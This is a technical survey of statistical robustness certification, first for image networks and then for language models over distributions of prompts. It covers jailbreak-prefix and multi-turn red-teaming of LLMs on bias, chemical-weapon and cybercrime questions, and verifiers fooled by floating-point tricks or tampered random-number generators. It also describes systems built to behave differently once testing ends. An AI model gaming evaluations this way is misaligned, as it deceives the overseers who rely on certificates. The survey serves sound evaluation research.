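When a network has thousands of inputs, uniform or independent noise can leave entire types of perturbation untested. In a 3,072-dimensional L2 ball of radius ε, for example, uniform sampling tests almost only the longest perturbations, because nearly all the volume lies close to the surface. A network that failed on every perturbation of length 0.3ε to 0.5ε would have a failure probability p of about 10⁻⁹²⁵. If an analyst instead drew the length uniformly between 0 and ε and then chose a random direction, about 20% of the samples would fail.

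Uniform noise in an L∞ ball has a similar gap. Raising all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by ε/2 is an ordinary change in brightness and stays well inside the ball. But under uniform noise the values change independently, so the changes mostly cancel. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average change reaches ε/2 with probability below 10⁻¹⁶⁶.

An analyst who is unsure of the distribution can bound p over a family of distributions. If no part of the square is more than four times as likely under the real noise as under uniform noise, p is at most 4 × 0.5% = 2%. The p-boxes described earlier fix only the distribution of each coordinate, and give p ≤ 10% here, however the coordinates depend on each other. Bounding p over all distributions on the square is the deterministic problem again, because one of them always returns the corner (1, 1), which gives p = 1.

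### Rotation, blur and weather

To test a network against rotation or a similar change, the analyst can draw the angle or other parameter at random instead of the pixel changes. *CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) and *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) do this for rotation, shifts, scaling, blur, brightness and contrast.

Even when a perturbation has only one parameter, networks withstand random values much better than adversarially chosen ones. In the PRoA experiments, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 76.8% of images correctly under random rotations of up to 35 degrees, but only 26.9% correctly at every angle in a grid search. PRoA certified, with 99.99% confidence, that 32.0% of the images had at most a 5% chance of failure. For a network adversarially trained against small pixel changes, it certified only 15.4%, so that training did not carry over to rotation.

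PRoA's figures are conservative because it counts a perturbation as passing only if every class probability changes by less than half the gap between the top two. A perturbation that moves the top two probabilities from 60% and 40% to 90% and 10% therefore counts as a failure, even though the network still gives the same answer, with a higher probability.

Certificates for two separate changes also don't guarantee robustness to both at once. In the CC-Cert experiments, an ordinary MNIST network withstood every tested brightness setting on 97.8% of images and every contrast setting on 98.8%, but every combination of the two on only 8.4%. For CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 58.4%, 91.6% and 0%.

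CC-Cert reports failure probabilities below 10⁻¹⁰ from 6,000 samples per image, where counting failures would take tens of billions. It measures Z, the largest change in any class probability. The prediction cannot change while Z is below d, half the gap between the top two classes, and Markov's inequality gives

P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[exp(tZ)] / exp(td) for any t > 0.

CC-Cert replaces the unknown expectation with an average over 200 samples and picks the t that gives the lowest bound. It does this 30 times and divides the largest of the 30 results by 0.9. If the standard deviation of exp(tZ) is about equal to its mean, as the proof assumes, the result is too low with probability at most (1/3)³⁰.

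That assumption can be badly wrong when failures are rare. Suppose the network always fails in a band of angles that makes up 0.01% of the range, and rotation leaves the class probabilities unchanged at all other angles. In 55% of runs, none of the 6,000 samples hits the band, so every Z is zero and CC-Cert returns a bound of practically zero, although p is 10⁻⁴. A Clopper–Pearson limit from the same samples would be looser but valid, at about 0.0008 with 99% confidence.

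Both papers leave worst-case proofs to future work, but such proofs should be feasible for some changes. A brightness change, for example, adds the same number to every pixel, so an exact verifier could treat that number as the network's only input and check its whole range.

No simple formula describes how weather changes an image. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) represents weather filters, style changes and even the opening or closing of eyes as directions in the latent space of an image generator. Its tool, GCERT, certifies the network along those directions. The certificate therefore depends on the assumption that the generator's fog resembles real fog, rather than on one about pixel noise.

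### From test images to future inputs

A certificate for one image applies only to that image, so a claim about future inputs needs a random sample of images as well as of perturbations. If 100 randomly chosen images all pass an exact check, we can say with 95% confidence that at least 97% of images from the same source would pass. Testing more perturbations on each image cannot improve that figure.

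Suppose a network fails on half the perturbations of 2% of images and never fails on the other images, so its overall failure rate is 1%. An analyst who tries 10,000 perturbations on each of 100 randomly chosen images has a 13% chance of seeing no failures in a million runs. If the analyst instead draws a new image for each perturbation, the chance of seeing no failures in only 1,000 runs is about 1 in 23,000.

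Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) measure what they call global robustness separately for each class. Their tool, gRoMA, averages a local score over 100 images per class, leaving out images the network misclassifies. The local score comes from an earlier tool, RoMA, which applies random perturbations to an image and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong class for each one. RoMA fits a normal distribution to these values, transforming them first if necessary, and uses the fitted tail to estimate how often the confidence exceeds a set limit.

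On a CIFAR-10 network, the robustness scores for each class ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes. Levy and colleagues conclude from weak evidence that airplanes are significantly more robust. For airplanes, they focused on one type, the Airbus A320-200, and compared it with whole classes. Their error margin is also 5 percentage points, more than ten times the difference between the scores.

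Even that margin depends on an assumed range of scores. Levy and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality with a range of five standard deviations on either side, which a single very fragile image could exceed. The inequality requires the full range of possible scores, 0 to 1. With that range, 100 images give no useful guarantee at a margin of 5 points, and reaching that margin at 99% confidence takes about 1,060 images per class.

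All these claims also assume that future inputs come from the distribution that the analyst sampled. Hashemi and colleagues state this condition for their conformal output sets, where a new perturbation must come from the same distribution as the calibration set. A larger shift in the distribution can raise the failure rate more. If the certified failure rate is 0.1% and 1% of future inputs come from conditions missing from the test, such as snow, the overall rate could rise to about 1.1%, and the rate during a snowstorm could be 100%.

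Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, accept that a material shift invalidates a certificate. They suggest retesting after every material update and using a monitor that recognises conditions outside the tested range and triggers a fallback, such as bringing a car to a safe stop. The monitor's own failure rate would also have to be measured, since it too may fail to recognise conditions such as snow.

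### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that floating-point rounding errors can invalidate a proof that assumes exact real arithmetic. They darkened images until MIPVerify, an exact verifier, could only just prove them robust, so that rounding errors might change the result. In 82 of 320 cases, they found an adversarial example inside the region MIPVerify had certified as safe.

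The 320 cases paired each of 64 images with each of five methods of computing the network's convolutions. One fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82 successes.

A safety margin seems an obvious repair: prove robustness at radius 0.1 and claim it only at 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, because a network can magnify rounding errors by an arbitrary factor. They discuss three sounder options:

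- The verifier can round every bound outwards, allowing for the errors of the particular program that runs the network.
- It can use exact fractions, which is probably too slow and is valid only if the network also runs exactly.
- The developer can quantize the network so coarsely that rounding to the nearest allowed value removes all numerical error.

The result of a floating-point calculation depends on the order of operations as well as their precision. In double precision, working from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The order can change with the hardware, the software library or the number of images in a batch. Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit this. One of them classified 98.11% of test images correctly on some set-ups and 0.11% on others. Each of the ten verifier configurations they tested wrongly certified at least two of the networks.

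Szász and colleagues do not offer a repaired verifier, but they expect that one would have to follow the deployed program's exact order of operations and precision, which is much easier if the program is deterministic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this problem for certificates based on Lipschitz constants.

Sampling tests have an advantage in handling rounding because they run the network itself. If an analyst runs them on the deployment hardware and software, the measured failure rate includes the effects of rounding.

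The certified radius in randomized smoothing comes from a theorem about exact Gaussian noise, and floating-point rounding can invalidate it. The theorem relies on noisy copies of two nearby images being hard to tell apart, but rounding can leave traces of the original values in the noisy copy, which a classifier can detect. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) built a classifier that receives a certified radius of 1.26 even though its smoothed prediction changes at a distance of about 0.82. Another of their classifiers receives a certified radius of 3 on each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, although each has an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

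Their repair rounds the noisy image to a fixed grid and draws the rounded values directly using random whole numbers, which prevents uncontrolled rounding. The certified radius for the first classifier then drops to 0.6, which is correct. If all images share the same noise, the repair adds only 0.05 seconds to the 9.82 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. Sharing the noise keeps each certificate valid, but an unlucky set of samples could spoil many certificates at once.

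The repair changed certified accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points on ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, so published smoothing results are probably about right for networks that were not designed to exploit the flaw.

### Random numbers and systems with memory

Statistical certificates also depend on the random-number generator, which produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting seed. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes attacks on randomized smoothing by someone who can alter the generator. The altered generator still passes the randomness tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) at their default settings, and the paper argues for stricter tests.

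A predictable seed is a simpler risk. A developer who knows which 4,603 perturbations the tester will use can retrain the network until it passes on all of them, and p may still be far above 0.001. The tester should pick the seed after the developer has submitted the final network, and use a cryptographic random number generator.

The binomial calculations assume independent samples. At 30 frames a second, 4,603 consecutive video frames cover about two and a half minutes of one drive, so they contain far less information than 4,603 independent inputs. To correct for this, the analyst can draw frames from many separate drives or count each drive as one sample.

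Baluta and colleagues also require the network to be "stateless", meaning that its answer doesn't depend on earlier queries. Voráček and Hein give an extreme example of a classifier that breaks this requirement: it returns one class for its first million calls and another afterwards. Any test of fewer than a million calls would give it a perfect result. They also cite the diesel scandal, in which cars detected the emissions test and behaved differently on the road, as a reason to expect some companies to exploit such gaps.

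Unlike an ordinary image classifier, a recurrent controller or a system that keeps learning in use has memory. The tester can make the samples independent by resetting such a system before every query, but p then applies only to a freshly started system. Treating a whole session as one sample avoids this limitation but takes much longer.

### Statistical evidence in regulation

According to Levy and Perl, neither the EU AI Act nor NIST's risk management framework specifies a numerical limit on failures or a method for checking whether a system meets one. The Act requires documentation that high-risk systems are accurate and robust, but does not prescribe the form of evidence. A developer could therefore submit a statistical certificate, but has no assurance that a regulator will accept it.

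Levy and Perl propose that a public authority first fix the threshold θ and the range of perturbations, and that the developer then test the system with RoMA and gRoMA. Having the authority set these would stop developers from choosing an easy test. The authority would also have to fix the distribution *within* the range, because p depends on how the inputs vary together. In the running example, p can be anything from 0 to just under 10% on the same square, even if x1 and x2 are each uniform.

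The second stage is less convincing. The case study reports no measurements. It considers an emergency braking system with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, taken from aviation. At 30 frames a second, that limit allows about 10⁻¹⁴ failures per frame if every failure counts. Levy and Perl suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to plan the sample size, but checking even a limit of 10⁻⁹ per frame would then take about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples. They also cite a comparison in which RoMA's estimates came within one percentage point of exact counts, but an error within that range could be ten million times as large as 10⁻⁹.

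For limits nearer 0.1%, an authority could keep the first stage and replace RoMA with an exact binomial test, which needs a few thousand samples and does not assume normality.

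## Certifying language models over distributions of prompts

Most of the methods above don't carry over to language models, because text has no natural perturbation set like the small ball around an image. Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, even though a complete rewording can preserve it. One substitute is to allow only edits that keep the meaning. *CluCERT*, by Wang, Jin and colleagues, certifies models against changes such as replacing words with synonyms, but such edits cover only a small part of what users type.

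A language model's input space is finite but enormous, with about 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 2,000 tokens. Exact verifiers need the model's weights and don't scale to networks as large as language models. Randomized smoothing needs only the outputs, but *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a smoothed language model would need orders of magnitude more computation. The outputs are also random, so the same prompt can get a harmless answer on one run and a harmful one on the next. No simple inequality on the outputs defines "harmful", so a second model, the judge, often has to classify the answers.

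Researchers can almost always find some prompt on which a model fails, so they usually ask how often it fails on prompts drawn from a stated distribution. The failure probability p then accounts for both the random choice of prompt and the randomness of the model's answer.

### LLMCert-B

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, built the first such framework for social bias, LLMCert-B (originally QuaCer-B). It works as follows:

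1. Take two prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as two requests to complete the same sentence about a profession, one for a man and one for a woman.
2. Draw a random prefix and put it in front of both.
3. Run the model on both prompts and let an automatic bias detector compare the answers.
4. Repeat with 50 independent prefixes and compute a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from the number of biased results.

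Each certificate applies to one pair of prompts and one distribution of prefixes. Chaudhary and colleagues used three distributions: strings of 100 random tokens, random variations on published jailbreaks, and jailbreaks with noise added to their internal numerical representation. The last requires access to the model's internals, so they could use it only on open models.

They certified nine models on 250 prompt pairs about gender and 48 about race. The table gives results for seven of the models on the gender prompts, converted to failure probabilities. The intervals are averages over the 250 certificates.

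| Model | Biased with no prefix | Random tokens | Jailbreak variations | Noisy jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0–8% | 58–78% | 48–70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.5% | 0–8% | 33–56% | not tested |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.8% | 0–8% | 17–40% | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 0.2% | 0–8% | 4–20% | not tested |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.1% | 0–7% | 1–10% | 11–27% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.2% | 0–7% | 0–9% | 0–7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.4% | 0–7% | 0–8% | not tested |

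The GPT-4 row shows that testing over a distribution of prompts can find problems that a fixed test misses. GPT-4 gave biased answers only 0.1% of the time with the main published jailbreak in its original form, so a benchmark containing only that jailbreak would not have revealed the problem.

Many of the other intervals are about as narrow as the method allows. If none of the 50 samples is biased, the interval runs from 0 to 7.1%, so the table cannot distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails 1% of the time. Averaging the intervals also wastes data. The 250 certificates use 12,500 samples, and if the prefixes were independent across prompts, Hoeffding's inequality would place the average failure rate within 1.2 percentage points of the observed average at the same confidence.

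Refusals usually count as unbiased, so a model can earn a good certificate by declining to answer.

### Fifty samples and a billion prompts

With no failures in 50 samples, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%, slightly below the interval's upper limit of 7.1%. For a system that answers a billion prompts a day from the same distribution, a 5.8% failure rate would mean 58 million failures a day.

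Showing that the failure probability p is below one in a million takes about 3 million samples without a failure. A system that answers a billion prompts a day could then still fail up to 1,000 times a day on average, and lowering that limit to one failure a day takes 3 billion samples. LLMCert-B needs one or two minutes for 50 samples, so a single certificate based on 3 million would take 6 to 12 weeks unless the analyst runs many samples in parallel. The forecasting methods for rare outputs need far fewer samples, but they rely on assumptions about the tail.

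### Known answers and whole conversations

Answers to factual questions are easier to check automatically than bias, because the correct answers can be known in advance. *Decoding Intelligence* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) introduced QuaCer-C, which certifies how well a model answers questions that require combining several facts. Its successor, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026), builds the prompts from knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, such as a drug and the disease it treats. A random part of the graph supplies a question, the relevant text and the correct answer. The certificates cover medicine and general knowledge, and they revealed weaknesses when the prompts contained natural noise.

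In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to conversations, counting a conversation as a failure if any answer in it reveals dangerous information about a given target. They prepared 100 related questions for each of 68 scenarios (28 on chemical and biological weapons, 40 on cybercrime) and defined four distributions over sequences of questions. They drew 50 sequences for each combination of scenario and distribution and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. The table gives the median 95% interval for each model under the distribution that produced the most failures.

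| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 1–17% | 0–11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0–11% | 20–47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10–34% | 32–61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21–49% | 43–72% |
| Mistral Large | 55–82% | 65–89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55–82% | 72–94% |

Fifty samples are enough here to show that DeepSeek-R1 fails often on these conversations, because the lower bound on its failure rate is 72%. Wang and colleagues also interpret a lower bound of 40% to mean that at least 40% of all possible sequences can cause a failure. This holds only if every sequence is equally likely. If some sequences are more likely than others, a few of them could account for the whole 40%.

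Certifying each turn separately and multiplying the results gives weak guarantees for long conversations. If every turn is safe with probability at least 99%, whatever came before, the bound for 100 turns is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) groups similar conversation states and models how the safety margin changes from turn to turn to try to slow this decay.

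### Certain bounds for a single prompt

For one fixed prompt, an analyst with the weights can bound p without any statistical error. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, use this for a form of branch and bound in which the regions are partial answers instead of boxes:

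1. Start with the empty answer, which has probability 1.
2. Take the most probable unresolved answer. If it is incomplete, run the model once to get the probability of each possible next token, and add the extended answers to the list.
3. If it is complete, check it with a fixed, deterministic test and record it as safe or as a violation.
4. Repeat until every unresolved answer has a probability below a chosen limit, or the computing budget runs out.

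If the violations found so far have a total probability of 0.10 and the safe answers 0.75, then p is between 0.10 and 0.25. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of expansion reaches a given limit with fewer runs of the model.

BEAVER was tested on five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts per task. A prompt counted as risky if p was above 10%. For Llama 3.3 70B on toxic language, BEAVER proved 279 prompts risky and one safe, and left 20 undecided. A baseline that sampled answers and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones proved only 34 risky.

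This baseline is weak because it must also reach certainty. An analyst who accepts 99% confidence can conclude that p is above 10% after two violations in two samples, since the chance of this would be at most 0.1² = 1% if p were 10% or less. Two answers of 32 tokens take 64 runs of the model, whereas BEAVER averaged 511 per prompt in this test, though it keeps tightening its bounds after the verdict is settled. Most of Llama's answers to these prompts were toxic, so two samples would often have been enough.

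BEAVER is much less able to show that a model is safe. On the toxicity task, its intervals for p were on average 0.22 to 0.39 wide, depending on the model, even with answers limited to 32 tokens. The number of plausible answers grows quickly with length, so proving that p is below one in a million for a page of text seems infeasible. The bounds also apply only to sampling at temperature 1, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged.

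Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the same tree of answers but prioritize branches that look likely to turn harmful. Their lower bound on p is valid even if the search chooses poor branches, because it adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers found. For one prompt and a small Llama model, they proved that p was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷, while a sampling test of the same size found no failures and gave an upper limit of 5.2%. The two limits differ by a factor of about 120,000. As Wadhwa and colleagues note, a lower bound can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe.

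BEAVER can also cover a distribution of prompts when combined with sampling. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts at random, counted those that BEAVER proved risky, and computed a Clopper–Pearson interval for the risky share. They counted undecided prompts as not risky, so the lower limit is valid for the true share. In the privacy test, a prompt is risky if the model outputs an email address from a leaked collection more than 10% of the time. They report with 95% confidence that at least 42% of prompts are risky for every model. However, each prompt contains five example addresses from the same domain as the target's. A model could often guess an address from their format, so the figure does not measure how much the models have memorised.

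### Errors of the judge

All these certificates bound how often the judge flags a failure, which can differ greatly from how often the model fails. Chaudhary and colleagues compared LLMCert-B's bias detector with human ratings of 490 pairs of answers. The detector agreed with the majority of raters on 76% of the pairs. It flagged 50% of the pairs that were biased according to the raters, and 93% of the pairs it flagged were biased by the same standard. These figures imply that the raters found bias in about 45% of the pairs, while the detector flagged only 24%, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

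Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates therefore understate bias, but suggest that combining many samples smooths out the detector's errors. More samples make the estimate of the flagged rate more precise, but they don't correct those errors. If the detector misses half of all failures, 50 samples with no flagged failures show that p is below 11.6%, not 5.8%.

An analyst who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. If r is the share of failures that the judge catches (its recall) and a is its false-alarm rate, then

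flagged rate = r·p + a·(1 − p), so p = (flagged rate − a) / (r − a).

With r = 0.5 and a = 0.03, a flagged rate of 10% means p is about 15%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with r and a estimated from human-labelled answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable for weak judges, because r − a is then close to zero and small errors in either rate have a large effect on the estimate of p.

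In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turn the correction into a threshold test. They conclude that p is below θ only if the flagged rate is below a + (r − a)θ, minus a margin for the uncertainty in all the estimates. The test can combine a small human-labelled set with a large set labelled only by the judge. Their main illustration uses a θ of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels.

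For small thresholds, using a judge can require more human labels than certifying without one. With θ = 1% and a judge like LLMCert-B's detector, a model that never fails has a flagged rate of 3%, and one that fails 1% of the time has a flagged rate of 3.47%. To tell these apart, the analyst must know the judge's false-alarm rate very precisely. Even with unlimited judge labels, a known recall and 3,500 human-labelled answers, a model that never fails would have only an even chance of passing at 95% confidence. Without the judge, 299 human-labelled answers with no failures would be enough.

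The margin also relies on a normal approximation, which is risky when the human-labelled set contains few failures. If the set contains only one failure and the judge happens to catch it, the estimated recall is 100% and its estimated variance is zero. The test then treats the judge as perfect at finding failures, even if it misses half of them.

Recall can be much lower than 50% in practice. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied AI agents that carry out transactions for customers and found that the judge caught about 20% of the failure patterns. In one batch that contained failures, it flagged nothing. The paper concludes that a flagged rate near zero is uninformative. This is too strong if the recall is known, since 10,000 unflagged answers and a recall of 20% would still show that p is below 0.15%. But a judge may miss one *type* of failure every time, and then no number of samples will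 reveal it.

Another approach is to certify the judge. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds a judge's overall error rate on the answers of a particular model. The judge either flags a failure or misses it, so p is at most the flagged rate plus this error rate. A certified error rate of 1% is therefore too high to show that p is below 1%. The certificate also stops holding if the developer changes the model, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or its sampling settings, or if users start sending different kinds of prompts.

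### Who chooses the prompts

The LLMCert-B results depend heavily on the choice of prefixes. Mistral 7B's failure probability is at most 8% with random tokens and at least 58% with jailbreak variations. Both certificates are valid, so a developer could publish only the favorable one, and a critic only the unfavorable one. BEAVER's toxicity prompts came from a set chosen for being challenging and were combined with adversarial system prompts, so its results are not estimates of how often ordinary users see toxic text.

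In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) propose a programming language for writing prompt distributions, which would at least make the choice of distribution explicit and easy to inspect. One of their programs generates driving scenes for models that interpret images. They used it to show with high confidence that Qwen-VL responds safely at most 10% of the time when turning right in the rain. Other researchers can rerun such a program on a new model or change the weather, but they still have to decide whether the generated scenes resemble real roads.

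No fixed distribution covers an attacker who adapts. Chaudhary and colleagues describe LLMCert-B's certificates as average-case because the prefixes are not provably the worst. One of the four distributions used by Wang and colleagues changes in response to the model's refusals, but it does so by a fixed rule, so the upper bound applies only to attackers who follow that rule. A lower bound is more robust because a real attacker can always copy the tester's method.

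A prompt that BEAVER classifies as safe can still produce a violation 10% of the time, so an attacker who sends it 22 times has a 90% chance of getting at least one.

A certificate against adaptive attackers would have to hold for every prompt. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* pursues this for models with a narrow purpose, such as customer support, by giving adversarial bounds on their tendency to produce off-topic text. Off-topic text is easier to define than harmful text, but a general-purpose assistant has no comparably narrow domain.
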